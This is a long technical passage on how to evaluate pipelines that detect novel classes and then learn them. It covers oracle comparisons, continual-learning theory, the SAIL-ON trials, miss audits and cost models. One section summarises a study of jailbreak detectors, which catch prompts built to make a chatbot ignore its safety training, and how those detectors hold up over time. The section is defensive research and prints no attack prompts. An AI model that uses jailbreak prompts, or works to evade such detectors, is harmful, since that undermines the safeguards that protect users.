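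The gains from perfecting each stage separately can also add up to less than the gain from perfecting both. Suppose the detector still runs after the update and accepts half of a class's inputs, and the classifier names 60% of the accepted ones correctly. Accuracy is then 30%. A perfect detector raises it to 60%, a gain of 30 points, and an ideal learner raises it to 50%, a gain of 20. Together they raise it to 100%, a gain of 70. An input has to pass both stages, so repairing one is worth more when the other already works.

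The perfect-detector run and the real run should have the same labelling budget. If the real run is limited to 200 labels while the perfect detector gives the learner every novel input, the difference between their results reflects both better detection and extra labelling. The evaluator should also decide whether the perfect detector only chooses training examples or also stops rejecting inputs at test time, and change one of these at a time.

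One more run can isolate the harm caused by easy examples. It gives the learner as many labels of each class as the real detector delivered, but draws them at random from all the inputs of that class. On the badger-fox line, the raccoon error rate would be 6.7% in this run, against 13.6% in the real pipeline.

Evaluators can't build an ideal learner, but joint training with plentiful labels for every class that received at least one label is a reasonable stand-in. They can easily simulate a perfect detector with the true labels, but it may set an unfair standard if the images don't contain enough information to tell the classes apart. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022) proposes a more realistic ceiling, which is to train the feature network on all the classes, including the ones that the test treats as unknown, and then run the detector on those features.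 If even this network can't separate the classes, either the network is too weak or the images lack the information. If it can, the gap between this ceiling and the ordinary detector's performance shows how much the detector loses by never having trained on the novel classes.

### Oracle tests in published work

Published experiments usually contain two or three of the four runs. For example, the 0.3-point gap that Kaymak and colleagues found comes from two runs. In the same experiments, a change that raised the detector's F-score by 2.6 points raised accuracy by 0.5 points. Their classifier was already on the flat part of its label curve, like class A at the higher prevalence.

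The incDFM experiments come closer to a full set. They begin with two classes and add one at a time, and at each step the system receives an unlabeled mixture of old images and images of the new class. One run trains the classifier on the images the detector flags, a second trains the same classifier on the true novel images, and a third trains on all the classes together. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

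| | CIFAR-10 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| All classes trained together | 93.1 | 91.1 |
| Perfect detector | 94.0 | 85.3 |
| incDFM | 92.0 | 74.6 |
| DFM (the same features, one threshold) | 75.2 | 60.8 |
| Softmax detector | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.6 | 55.8 |

Rios and colleagues describe incDFM as very close to the perfect detector on all their datasets. This holds for CIFAR-10, where it trails by two points, but it trails by almost 11 on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that they grouped into nine phyla. On iNaturalist, incDFM scores 16.5 points below joint training, with 10.7 points attributed to detection errors and 5.8 to learning one class at a time. This calculation removes the detection errors first and then switches to joint training. The reverse order could give a different split, but it requires training on all the flagged images together,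 errors included, which Rios and colleagues did not do.

Another experiment measured how a detector's mistakes damage its later work. After each class, the detector updated its record of what is familiar, using the images it had flagged in one version and the true novel images in the other. On the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, the softmax detector's average AUROC was 67.2% with the true images and 45.7% with its own flags, which is worse than guessing. Generalized ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, fell from 69.5% to 56.0%, while incDFM fell only from 96.1% to 95.9%. The Mahalanobis detector also lost almost nothing, but it scored only 58.8% even with the true images. A small gap between the two versions can therefore mean either that the detector makes few errors or that it is too poor for clean data to help.

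These problems got worse when novel images were rarer. When the ratio of old to new images rose from 1:1 to 4:1, the AUPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.2% to 95.0% for incDFM and from 63.5% to 34.6% for the softmax detector. Part of the drop comes from the measure, since random guessing would score 50% at the first ratio and 20% at the second. But lower precision also means that a larger share of the automatic labels are wrong, which harms a system that relies on its own flags. Even the 4:1 mixture is 20% novel, five times the higher prevalence in the running example.

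The 2024 study by Rios and colleagues compares their method, COUQ, with an oracle that receives true labels for everything. Averaged over five image collections and three backbones, the oracle's accuracy was 77.0% and COUQ's was 65.7%. Detection errors can't account for all of that 11-point gap, because the oracle also had far more labels: people labelled only 2.5% to 5% of the images for COUQ. Testing a perfect detector with the same small number of labels would have separated the effect of detection errors from the effect of having fewer labels.

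CCIC, an earlier method that learns from partly labelled data, relies on an oracle to ensure that unlabelled images come only from new classes. In tests where old and new classes arrived together, CCIC averaged 46.7%, against 73.6% for COUQ with the same ResNet50 backbone. Running CCIC with a perfect detector in front of it would have shown how much of the gap came from the broken assumption.

### A theory that links detection to learning

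Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) argue mathematically in *Open-World Continual Learning* that a system cannot learn classes in stages without good detection. Their argument concerns a classifier that learns classes in groups, such as badger, fox and hare before deployment and raccoon and boar afterwards, and must then choose among all of them. Three of these researchers later worked on the system of Kaymak and colleagues.

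The theory splits this choice into two parts. For a raccoon photograph,

P(raccoon) = P(raccoon, given that it belongs to the new group) × P(new group).

If the classifier gives the new group a probability of 0.7, and gives raccoon 0.9 within that group, its overall probability for raccoon is 0.63. The usual training loss for a correct answer is the negative logarithm of its probability. The total loss, −ln 0.63 = 0.462, is therefore the sum of 0.357 for choosing the group and 0.105 for choosing raccoon within it, so reducing either one while the other stays the same reduces the total.

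The split assumes that classes do not overlap, either within a group or across groups, so that every input belongs to exactly one class. A night photograph that could equally well show a raccoon or a badger violates this assumption, as does a system that learns "dog" in one group and "poodle" in the next.

Choosing the group is where detection comes in. Suppose each group has its own detector, which gives the probability that an input belongs to that group and treats the classes of all the other groups as novel. Dividing each detector's probability by the sum over all detectors gives a probability for each group. Kim and colleagues prove that if every detector has a small loss, the choice of group has a small loss too. They also prove the reverse, that a good choice of group yields a good detector for each group. If the detectors' losses are at most δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and the input belongs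 to group 1, the loss for choosing the group is at most

e^δ₁ × [(1 − e^−δ₁) + (1 − e^−δ₂) + …].

The sum has one term per group, so detectors of the same quality give a weaker guarantee as the number of groups grows. Suppose each detector gives a score of 0.9 to inputs from its own group and 0.1 to all others. With two groups, the correct group gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, of the total score. With ten, it gets 0.9/(0.9 + 9 × 0.1), or 50%.

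Kim and colleagues conclude from these steps that good choices within groups and good detection are together necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning. Both are necessary because neither part of the loss can be negative, so the total is small only if both parts are small. An earlier version of the theory, *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022), reached the same conclusion for classes the system has already learned. The 2023 version extends it to classes the system hasn't learned by adding one more group for everything unknown. The unknown group's score is the probability that all the detectors reject the input. If two detectors each give an input 0.1, that score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dividing it by the sum of the three scores, 1.01, gives an 80% probability that the input is unknown.

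The theory describes a classifier that has already finished training and doesn't account for where the training labels came from, so it doesn't prove that a better first stage produces a better second stage. In terms of the earlier formula, it covers the rejections r and the confusion between old and new classes, but not the number of labels n. A team could flag novel inputs badly, receive 12 labels for class B, and still satisfy the theory if the updated classifier separated the groups well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that any detection error "will propagate to the continual learning phase", and leave live detection and labelling to future work.

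Kim and colleagues' experiments test the part that the theory covers. They took 13 existing methods that had learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten groups and applied ODIN, which rescales a trained network's scores and slightly alters each image to make detection easier. ODIN helped some methods and hurt others, but in 12 of the 13 cases accuracy moved in the same direction as AUROC. The size of the effect varied widely. For DER++, which replays stored images, AUROC rose by 2.2 points and accuracy by 1.6, while for the bias-correction method BiC, AUROC fell by 1.2 points and accuracy by 4.3. The exception was LwF, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs. Its AUROC fell by 1.2 points but its accuracy rose by 6.6. They explain that LwF strongly favours recent classes and that the rescaling happened to correct this.

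Replacing ODIN with CSI, a stronger detection method that trains on rotated copies of images as if they were extra classes, produced larger gains. For HAT, which protects the parameters that earlier groups depend on, AUROC rose from 77.8% to 84.5% and accuracy from 41% to 63%. But CSI also changes how the network learns its features, so detection wasn't the only thing that improved. Accuracy when the network was told each image's group also rose, from 84% to 92%. An answer that is right overall is also right within its group, so dividing overall accuracy by within-group accuracy gives the share of within-group successes that stayed correct when the network had to choose the group too. That share rose from 49% to 69%, which suggests that most of the improvement, though not all, came from choosing the group.

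### Why the best parts may not make the best pair

If detection and learning contributed independently, a team could pick the best detector and the best learning method separately. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 462 combinations on CIFAR-100. They trained 15 class-incremental learning methods and applied 14 detectors to each, for 210 combinations. They also paired six of the learning methods with each of three training techniques that prepare a network for novel inputs, then applied the 14 detectors to the 18 results, for another 252. The classes arrived in 5, 10 or 20 equal groups, and at each step the detector had to separate the classes learned so far from those still to come. The researchers ran every configuration with three class orders.

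The table shows some results for ten groups, in percent. The AUROC is for the softmax detector and was calculated from the gains reported in the benchmark.

| | Average incremental accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data so far | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| BiC | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 | 65.5 |
| Plain replay of stored images | 54.4 | 64.8 |
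| LwF | 45.6 | 61.3 |

Retraining on all the data ranks first in both accuracy and AUROC, so forgetting harms detection as well as accuracy. Among the incremental methods, higher accuracy does not always come with better detection. DynamicER, which adds a new feature network for each group, ranks second in accuracy but has the lowest AUROC. LwF is 14 points less accurate than DynamicER but detects novel classes better. The differences among BiC, ER-ACE and plain replay are too small to rank those three confidently.

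A detector's rank also depends on the learner. Mahalanobis distance looked like the worst detector overall, yet it scored 12 points higher with iCaRL than with the fully retrained network. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because iCaRL classifies by distance from stored class averages. The simplest scores, such as the highest softmax probability and the energy score, were the most reliable across learners, so they are a sensible default for a team that can't test many detector-learner pairs.

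The largest interactions came from the techniques applied during training. Outlier exposure trains the network to give unconfident answers on a large set of unrelated images. With plain replay, it raised the AUROC by 6.9 points and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. With iCaRL, it lowered the AUROC by 7.6 points and accuracy by 32.8 points. LogitNorm stops a network from becoming confident just by producing larger scores. With BiC, it raised the AUROC by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy by 24 points.

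The benchmark measures how learning affects detection, which matters for the next round of novel classes. Every learner received complete and correct labels whatever the detector flagged, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of detection on learning. A detector and learner that do well on it together could still do badly as a pipeline if the detector rarely flagged one of the classes.

The number of training runs is one obstacle to closing that gap. When the labels don't depend on the detector, the 14 detectors can share trained models, so 33 models are enough for all 462 combinations at a given class order and number of groups. If each detector chose the inputs that people labelled, every combination would need its own training run, for a total of 462. A team could use the shared models to pick three or four combinations, then run those with labels for the inputs each detector chose.

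## Measuring the pipeline over repeated rounds and in live use

A test with only one update does not cover a deployed system's second round. By then, the classes learned in the first round count as known, so flagging an input from one of them as novel, which was correct before the update, is a false alarm that wastes a label.

Suppose a second batch of 10,000 inputs arrives, with 9,500 from the original classes, 300 from A, 100 from B and 100 from a new class, C. The updated detector still flags 5% of the original classes and of A, but it flags 30% of B. That makes 475 + 15 + 30 = 520 false alarms on 9,900 inputs. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.3%, even though the system sends back 30% of B. An evaluator should therefore report false alarms separately for the classes learned in each round.

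The detector also needs a new threshold. The conformal method sets it using held-back inputs with the same class mix as the known inputs now arriving. Of 999 such inputs, about 30 should come from A and 10 from B. But if people labelled only 200 inputs from the first queue, B has 12 or 13 labels, and using ten for calibration leaves two or three for training. If the team leaves A and B out of the held-back set, the 5% limit covers only the original classes.

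Small losses add up over many rounds. If each update makes the classifier misclassify 2% of the old inputs it still gets right, a test with one update shows a 2% loss, but the loss after ten updates is about 18%. Wrong automatic labels stay in the training data, which is how the softmax detector in the incDFM tests ended up worse than guessing. Missing a new class does less lasting harm, because the class may appear again later.

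### Testing detection before each learning step

Average incremental accuracy and average forgetting measure the classifier over the rounds but not the detector. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, score both the classifier and the detector. They divide a dataset's classes into N groups. Before learning each group after the first, the system has to distinguish that group's test images from those of the groups it has already learned, which gives N − 1 detection tests. As in live use, the novel classes in each test are the ones the system learns next. Unlike in live use, the system receives complete labels for each group regardless of what the detector flagged, as in the 462-combination benchmark.

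Their main finding was that groups of classes learned earlier had considerably more false alarms than recent ones. They used a frozen pretrained network with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) as the classifier on top. A KAN learns the shape of its activation functions, and each part of a function responds only to a narrow range of inputs, so training on new classes disturbs the old ones less. After the system had learned all groups but one, they measured detection with each learned group in turn as the known classes.

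The rates for each group appear only in a chart, but the published tables show the effect on the averages. The figures below are percentages for a collection of 200 bird species, averaged over runs with 5, 10 and 20 groups. "Last" is the final detection test and "average" covers all rounds.

| Classifier | FPR95, last | FPR95, average | AUROC, last | AUROC, average | Accuracy, last | Accuracy, average |
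|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 68.7 | 59.2 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 68.0 | 79.4 |
| KAN | 63.5 | 56.0 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 78.4 | 85.4 |
| Their method | 55.8 | 52.2 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 78.0 | 85.2 |

The paper doesn't state which FPR95 convention it follows, but it attributes high values to old known images that the system mistakes for novel ones. If so, the KAN system wrongly flags 63.5% of known images in the last round, against 56.0% on average. Compared with the linear layer, the KAN raised final accuracy by ten points but lowered FPR95 by only five, so a system can remember its old classes fairly well and still flag their images as novel.

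The method gives older groups narrower response ranges and multiplies the softmax confidence by the image's similarity to a learned summary of the nearest group. It reduced the gap between the last round and the average from 7.5 points to 3.7 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

The evidence that the method works is weaker than the evidence that the problem exists. Each result averages three runs with different class orders. On a second dataset, which has 20 groups of drawings, sketches and other renderings, the plain KAN had an FPR95 of 44.0% with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so the new method's 42.6% is well within one standard deviation. The choice of detection score can also matter more than the classifier. On the birds with ten groups, the full method had an FPR95 of 68.3% with its default softmax score, while the plain KAN had 57.0% with the largest raw score.

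Udayangani and colleagues don't fix a threshold in their tests, but for deployment they suggest estimating one from the newest group's data or from a small validation set. Their own finding is a reason not to rely on the newest group, because if the system is most confident about recent classes, a threshold that accepts 95% of them might accept only 80% of the oldest ones.

Their design also can't show the problem seen with class B, a recent class with a high false alarm rate because it has few labels, since every group in their tests arrives with its full training set. In a live pipeline both effects occur, and the oldest and newest classes could perform worst.

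### Novelty that enters partway through a run

Those tests give the system no signal of when novelty begins, but they also don't score how quickly it notices. The SAIL-ON programme, which the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, did score this. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. Ten teams built systems without knowing what novelties to expect, and six teams built the tests. Each trial begins with ordinary inputs, then a novelty enters at a point hidden from the system and stays. A baseline system that cannot adapt goes through the same trial, and the evaluators repeat the procedure with different entry points.

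Three measures matter most here:

share of correctly detected trials = trials in which the system announces novelty after it enters, and not before ÷ all trials

inputs needed to detect = inputs after the entry point that the system still treats as normal, averaged over the correctly detected trials

novelty reaction performance = the system's performance after novelty enters ÷ the baseline's performance before it enters

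A separate measure counts the trials with at least one false alarm before the entry point. In a hypothetical set of 20 trials, a system signals novelty too early in four, never in two, and correctly in 14 (70%), after 25 inputs on average. A more conservative system might detect only the six most obvious novelties, after five inputs on average. It looks five times as fast because the average leaves out the 14 trials it failed, so the average delay means little without the share of correctly detected trials.

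The definitions of delay and reaction performance vary a little. *NovPhy* includes the input on which the system raises the alarm, which makes the delay one higher. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* measures reaction performance over only the last 100 inputs of a trial. Holder and colleagues measure it over all inputs after the entry point, and separately over the first 10% of them to show whether a system recovered slowly.

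Reaction performance also depends on how accurate the system was before the novelty, not just on how well it recovered. If the baseline is 80% accurate before the novelty and the system is 72% accurate afterwards, the ratio is 0.90. But if the system was 88% accurate before, it has kept only 82% of its own performance. Systems can start ahead of the baseline in practice. Holder, Eaves and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, tested a system that recognises what people are doing from household sensors, and better tuning put it ahead in some cases before anything novel happened.

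They ran 90 trials for each of eight kinds of novelty. Each trial lasted 200 days, and the novelty entered between day 30 and day 50. The system found out whether its answers were right only after it had announced a novelty. A system that waits until it is sure will avoid early false alarms, but it gets no feedback while it waits and so adapts later. Timing therefore links detection to adaptation here, as the labels do in NoveltyTask.

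A system that detects changes more accurately may still not recover from them better. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, tested a program that plays Monopoly in trials of 100 games, with one change to the game partway through each trial. The program won 76% of games before any change. After easy changes to amounts such as rents, it detected the change correctly in 90% of trials and won 70% of games. After hard changes to features such as the order of the properties, it detected the change correctly in only 32% of trials but won 82% of games. One of the programme's lessons, according to Holder and colleagues, is that how well a system reacts to novelty does not depend directly on accurate detection.

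The lesson applies poorly to classifiers. The Monopoly program reads the new rents and positions off the board and can use them without announcing a change. A classifier can't name a raccoon until someone supplies the name, and Holder and colleagues note that systems for perceptual tasks need feedback such as labels.

For images, DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used the protocol in *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*. The system receives images in small batches and returns a single probability that novelty has entered the run, along with K + 1 class scores for each image. In half of the conditions, the system has to detect when novelty enters. In the other half, the evaluator tells it which image was the first after the change. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much the system loses by not knowing when novelty entered, much as comparison with an oracle detector shows the loss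 from imperfect flags.

The list of possible answers never grows in this protocol. A system may adapt internally, but it cannot answer with a new class such as "raccoon", so the protocol tests only the detection stage. A related protocol, described in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*, adds an answer for each cluster of novel images that the system discovers, but DARPA did not use it in its evaluation.

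The number of inputs needed to detect a change depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose the running example's detector monitors only the number of flags, starting when novelty enters, and announces a change when the count is three standard deviations above normal. It normally flags 5% of inputs. At 4% prevalence it flags 8%, so after n inputs the expected excess is 0.03n and the standard deviation is √(n × 0.05 × 0.95). The excess reaches three standard deviations after about 475 inputs. At 0.4% prevalence the detector flags only 5.3% of inputs, and the same rule needs about 47,500 inputs. Labelling the queue of flagged inputs is much quicker, because even at 0.4% prevalence about one in 313 inputs is a novel one that joins the queue, and one label is enough to confirm the change.

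In *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams*, Gaudreault (2026) varied other properties of the stream, such as the time between the arrivals of new classes and the share of data available for initial training, and found that they also substantially affected the performance of detection algorithms. Studies often leave these settings out, which makes their scores hard to compare. The thesis's table of detection times has an empty cell wherever an algorithm never found a class, whereas an average over successes would leave out those failures. *Prioritizing the Essential*, the journal version of the evaluation chapter, reports that the field has no consensus on how to evaluate such systems.

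### Security tests in time order

Security is the clearest example of live use, because attackers produce new classes on purpose. The evaluator has to keep the data in chronological order. A random split would train the detector on December's attacks and test it on attacks from the previous March, making it seem able to handle attacks that appeared after its training.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated February to December 2023, to test detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. They trained a language model to classify prompts using human labels from the first month, then tested it on the following months. When they left this detector unchanged, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

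They compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week. One used human labels for each week's prompts. The other used its own predictions as labels, so it needed no human labels after the first month. The table gives the share of attacks caught over the whole test period, at two false-alarm rates on benign prompts.

| | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First month only, then fixed | 98.0% | 95.8% |
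| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling matched complete human labelling because the attacks changed slowly. Each week's prompts were similar enough to the previous week's that the old detector labelled nearly all of them correctly, and the new detector, trained on those labels, could then handle the next small change.

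The benefit shrank when the conditions were harder. With human labels for only the first week, and at 0.3% false alarms, the fixed detector caught 95.5% of attacks and the self-labelling one 97.3%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly brought self-labelling down to 95.6%, no better than doing nothing, while human labels kept it at 99.8%. Using only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also hurt, lowering the catch at 1% false alarms from 99.8% to 97.8%. Uncertain inputs are often worth a person's time, but they are the ones where the detector's own labels are most likely to be wrong. (Piet and colleagues repeated only the main comparison, ten times, and the fixed detector's results varied by about two points, so small differences in the other runs mean little.)

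Self-labelling failed on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two families of automatically generated attacks that are not in the collection, and it flagged 9% of one and 12% of the other. A second detector, which examines the chatbot's responses and does not learn from the stream, flagged 40% and 59%. The retrained detector kept up with variations on known classes but missed most attacks from the two novel ones, and the 99.7% figure does not reflect this.

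The collection may also make the drift look gentler than it was. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten attacks at random from 76 published prompts, favouring those that website votes showed to be popular or rising. This produced 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks. The same texts therefore recur for months with different requests attached, and a detector that has learned one of them will recognise it again. The share of benign prompts is also unrealistic. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, over 99% of the best detectors' alerts would be correct on this mix, but if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, half of the alerts would be false.

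As a test of a whole pipeline, the study is limited because it compares only two levels of labeling, none after the first month and every prompt, which would mean roughly 540 labels a week. A security team would want to know how well the detector performs with 20 or 50 labels a week, and whether people should label prompts from the queue, uncertain prompts or a random sample. The detector also classifies prompts only as attack or benign, so a new family of attacks never becomes a separate class.

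Malware classifiers face the same drift, and Piet and colleagues note that researchers had already applied continuous learning to Android malware and network intrusion. A test of such a classifier would train it on files up to a given month and score it on the next month's files before anyone labels them. The test would then give the classifier a fixed number of analysts' labels and repeat. Plotting misses against labels per month would show which classifier needs the fewest labels to meet a given standard, which can't be determined from accuracy on a fully labelled run.

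### Estimating misses when nobody knows the truth

In live use, inputs arrive without labels. Labelling the queue of flagged inputs reveals the false alarms, but not the novel inputs that the detector missed. To estimate how many it missed, the team has to label a random sample of the inputs that the detector did not flag.

In the running example, the detector flags 800 of 10,000 inputs, and the other 9,200 include 80 novel ones. A random audit of 500 unflagged inputs should find about four of these, since 500 × 80/9,200 = 4.3. If it finds exactly four, the estimated miss rate is 0.8% of the unflagged inputs, or 74 misses. The exact 95% interval for four in 500 is 0.22% to 2.04%, or between 20 and 187 misses among the 9,200 inputs. The interval excludes any rate at which the chance of finding four or more misses, or of finding four or fewer, is below 2.5%.

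The queue contained 320 novel inputs, so the estimated recall is 320/(320 + 74) = 81%. This is close to the true 80%, but the interval runs from 63% to 94%. The audit also gives the prevalence, about 3.9%, which can't be estimated from the queue alone.

An audit that finds no novel inputs still puts an upper limit on how many the detector missed. If a share p of the unflagged inputs were novel, 500 random ones would contain none with probability (1 − p)^500. This falls to 5% when p is 0.6%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of the unflagged inputs are novel, or about 55 of the 9,200. Dividing three by the size of the audit also gives 0.6%.

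At the lower prevalence, that bound is nearly useless. The detector flags 530 inputs, 32 of them novel, and misses eight novel inputs among the other 9,470. An audit of 500 unflagged inputs would find none of the eight about 65% of the time. The team could then rule out more than 57 misses, but 57 misses and 32 catches would mean a recall of only 36%. Even if the detector missed 20 of the 40 novel inputs, an audit of 500 would find none of them about a third of the time.

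Sampling more heavily near the threshold makes the estimate somewhat more precise. Suppose 60 of the 80 misses are among the 1,200 unflagged inputs closest to the threshold, and 20 are among the other 8,000. If people label 250 inputs from each part and the team scales up each part's count separately, the standard deviation of the estimate is 30 misses, compared with 38 for a plain random audit of 500 inputs. A plain random audit would need about 800 labels to do as well. Auditing only the inputs near the threshold would miss cases such as a raccoon that the classifier confidently calls a badger.

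The audit also depends on careful labelling. If annotators wrongly call 1% of known animals novel, 500 inputs produce about five false misses, more than the four real ones. A second person should check each apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

### Putting a price on the errors

The audit and the queue together supply most of what a team needs to compare detectors by cost. Over a fixed period,

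cost = (price of a label × labels) + (harm of a false alarm × false alarms) + (harm of a miss × misses) + (harm of a day's delay × days of delay).

The first term already covers the label that a false alarm uses up, so the penalty for a false alarm should include only further harm, such as holding up a legitimate customer. Delay here is the time between a new class's first arrival and its tenth labelled example, when the team runs an update.

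Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive each day, and all the novel ones belong to one class. A label costs $1, a false alarm costs a further $0.50, a miss costs $10, and each day of delay costs $50. The sensitive detector, from the running example, flags 5% of known inputs and 80% of novel ones. The strict detector flags 1% of known inputs and 50% of novel ones. The table covers ten days, or 10,000 inputs.

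| | Sensitive, 4% novel | Strict, 4% novel | Sensitive, 0.4% novel | Strict, 0.4% novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 800 | 296 | 530 | 120 |
| False alarms | 480 | 96 | 498 | 100 |
| Misses | 80 | 200 | 8 | 20 |
| Days of delay | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Cost | $1,856 | $2,369 | $1,015 | $620 |

At the higher prevalence, the sensitive detector costs $513 less than the strict one because it avoids 120 misses. At the lower prevalence, it avoids only 12 misses while its false alarms cost nearly as much as before, so the strict detector costs $395 less. The two cost the same at a prevalence of about 2.1%. AUROC doesn't reflect this reversal because it is 0.875 for the sensitive detector and 0.745 for the strict one at any prevalence.

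The ranking also depends on the prices. When 0.4% of inputs are novel, the sensitive detector is worth its extra labels if a miss costs more than about $43. A wildlife survey might set the cost of a miss far below that and a hospital far above it, so the team should agree on the prices before it sees the results.

With one audit of 500 inputs at the higher prevalence, the estimated number of misses could be anywhere from 20 to 187, which puts the sensitive detector's total cost between about $1,260 and $2,930. That range includes the strict detector's $2,369, so the team couldn't yet tell which to choose. Pooling the audits from four ten-day periods, with about 17 misses found among 2,000 inputs, would narrow the range to 45 to 125 misses per period and the sensitive detector's total to at most about $2,310. Those audits cost $2,000 in labels, which the sensitive detector's savings would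 cover in another 40 days.
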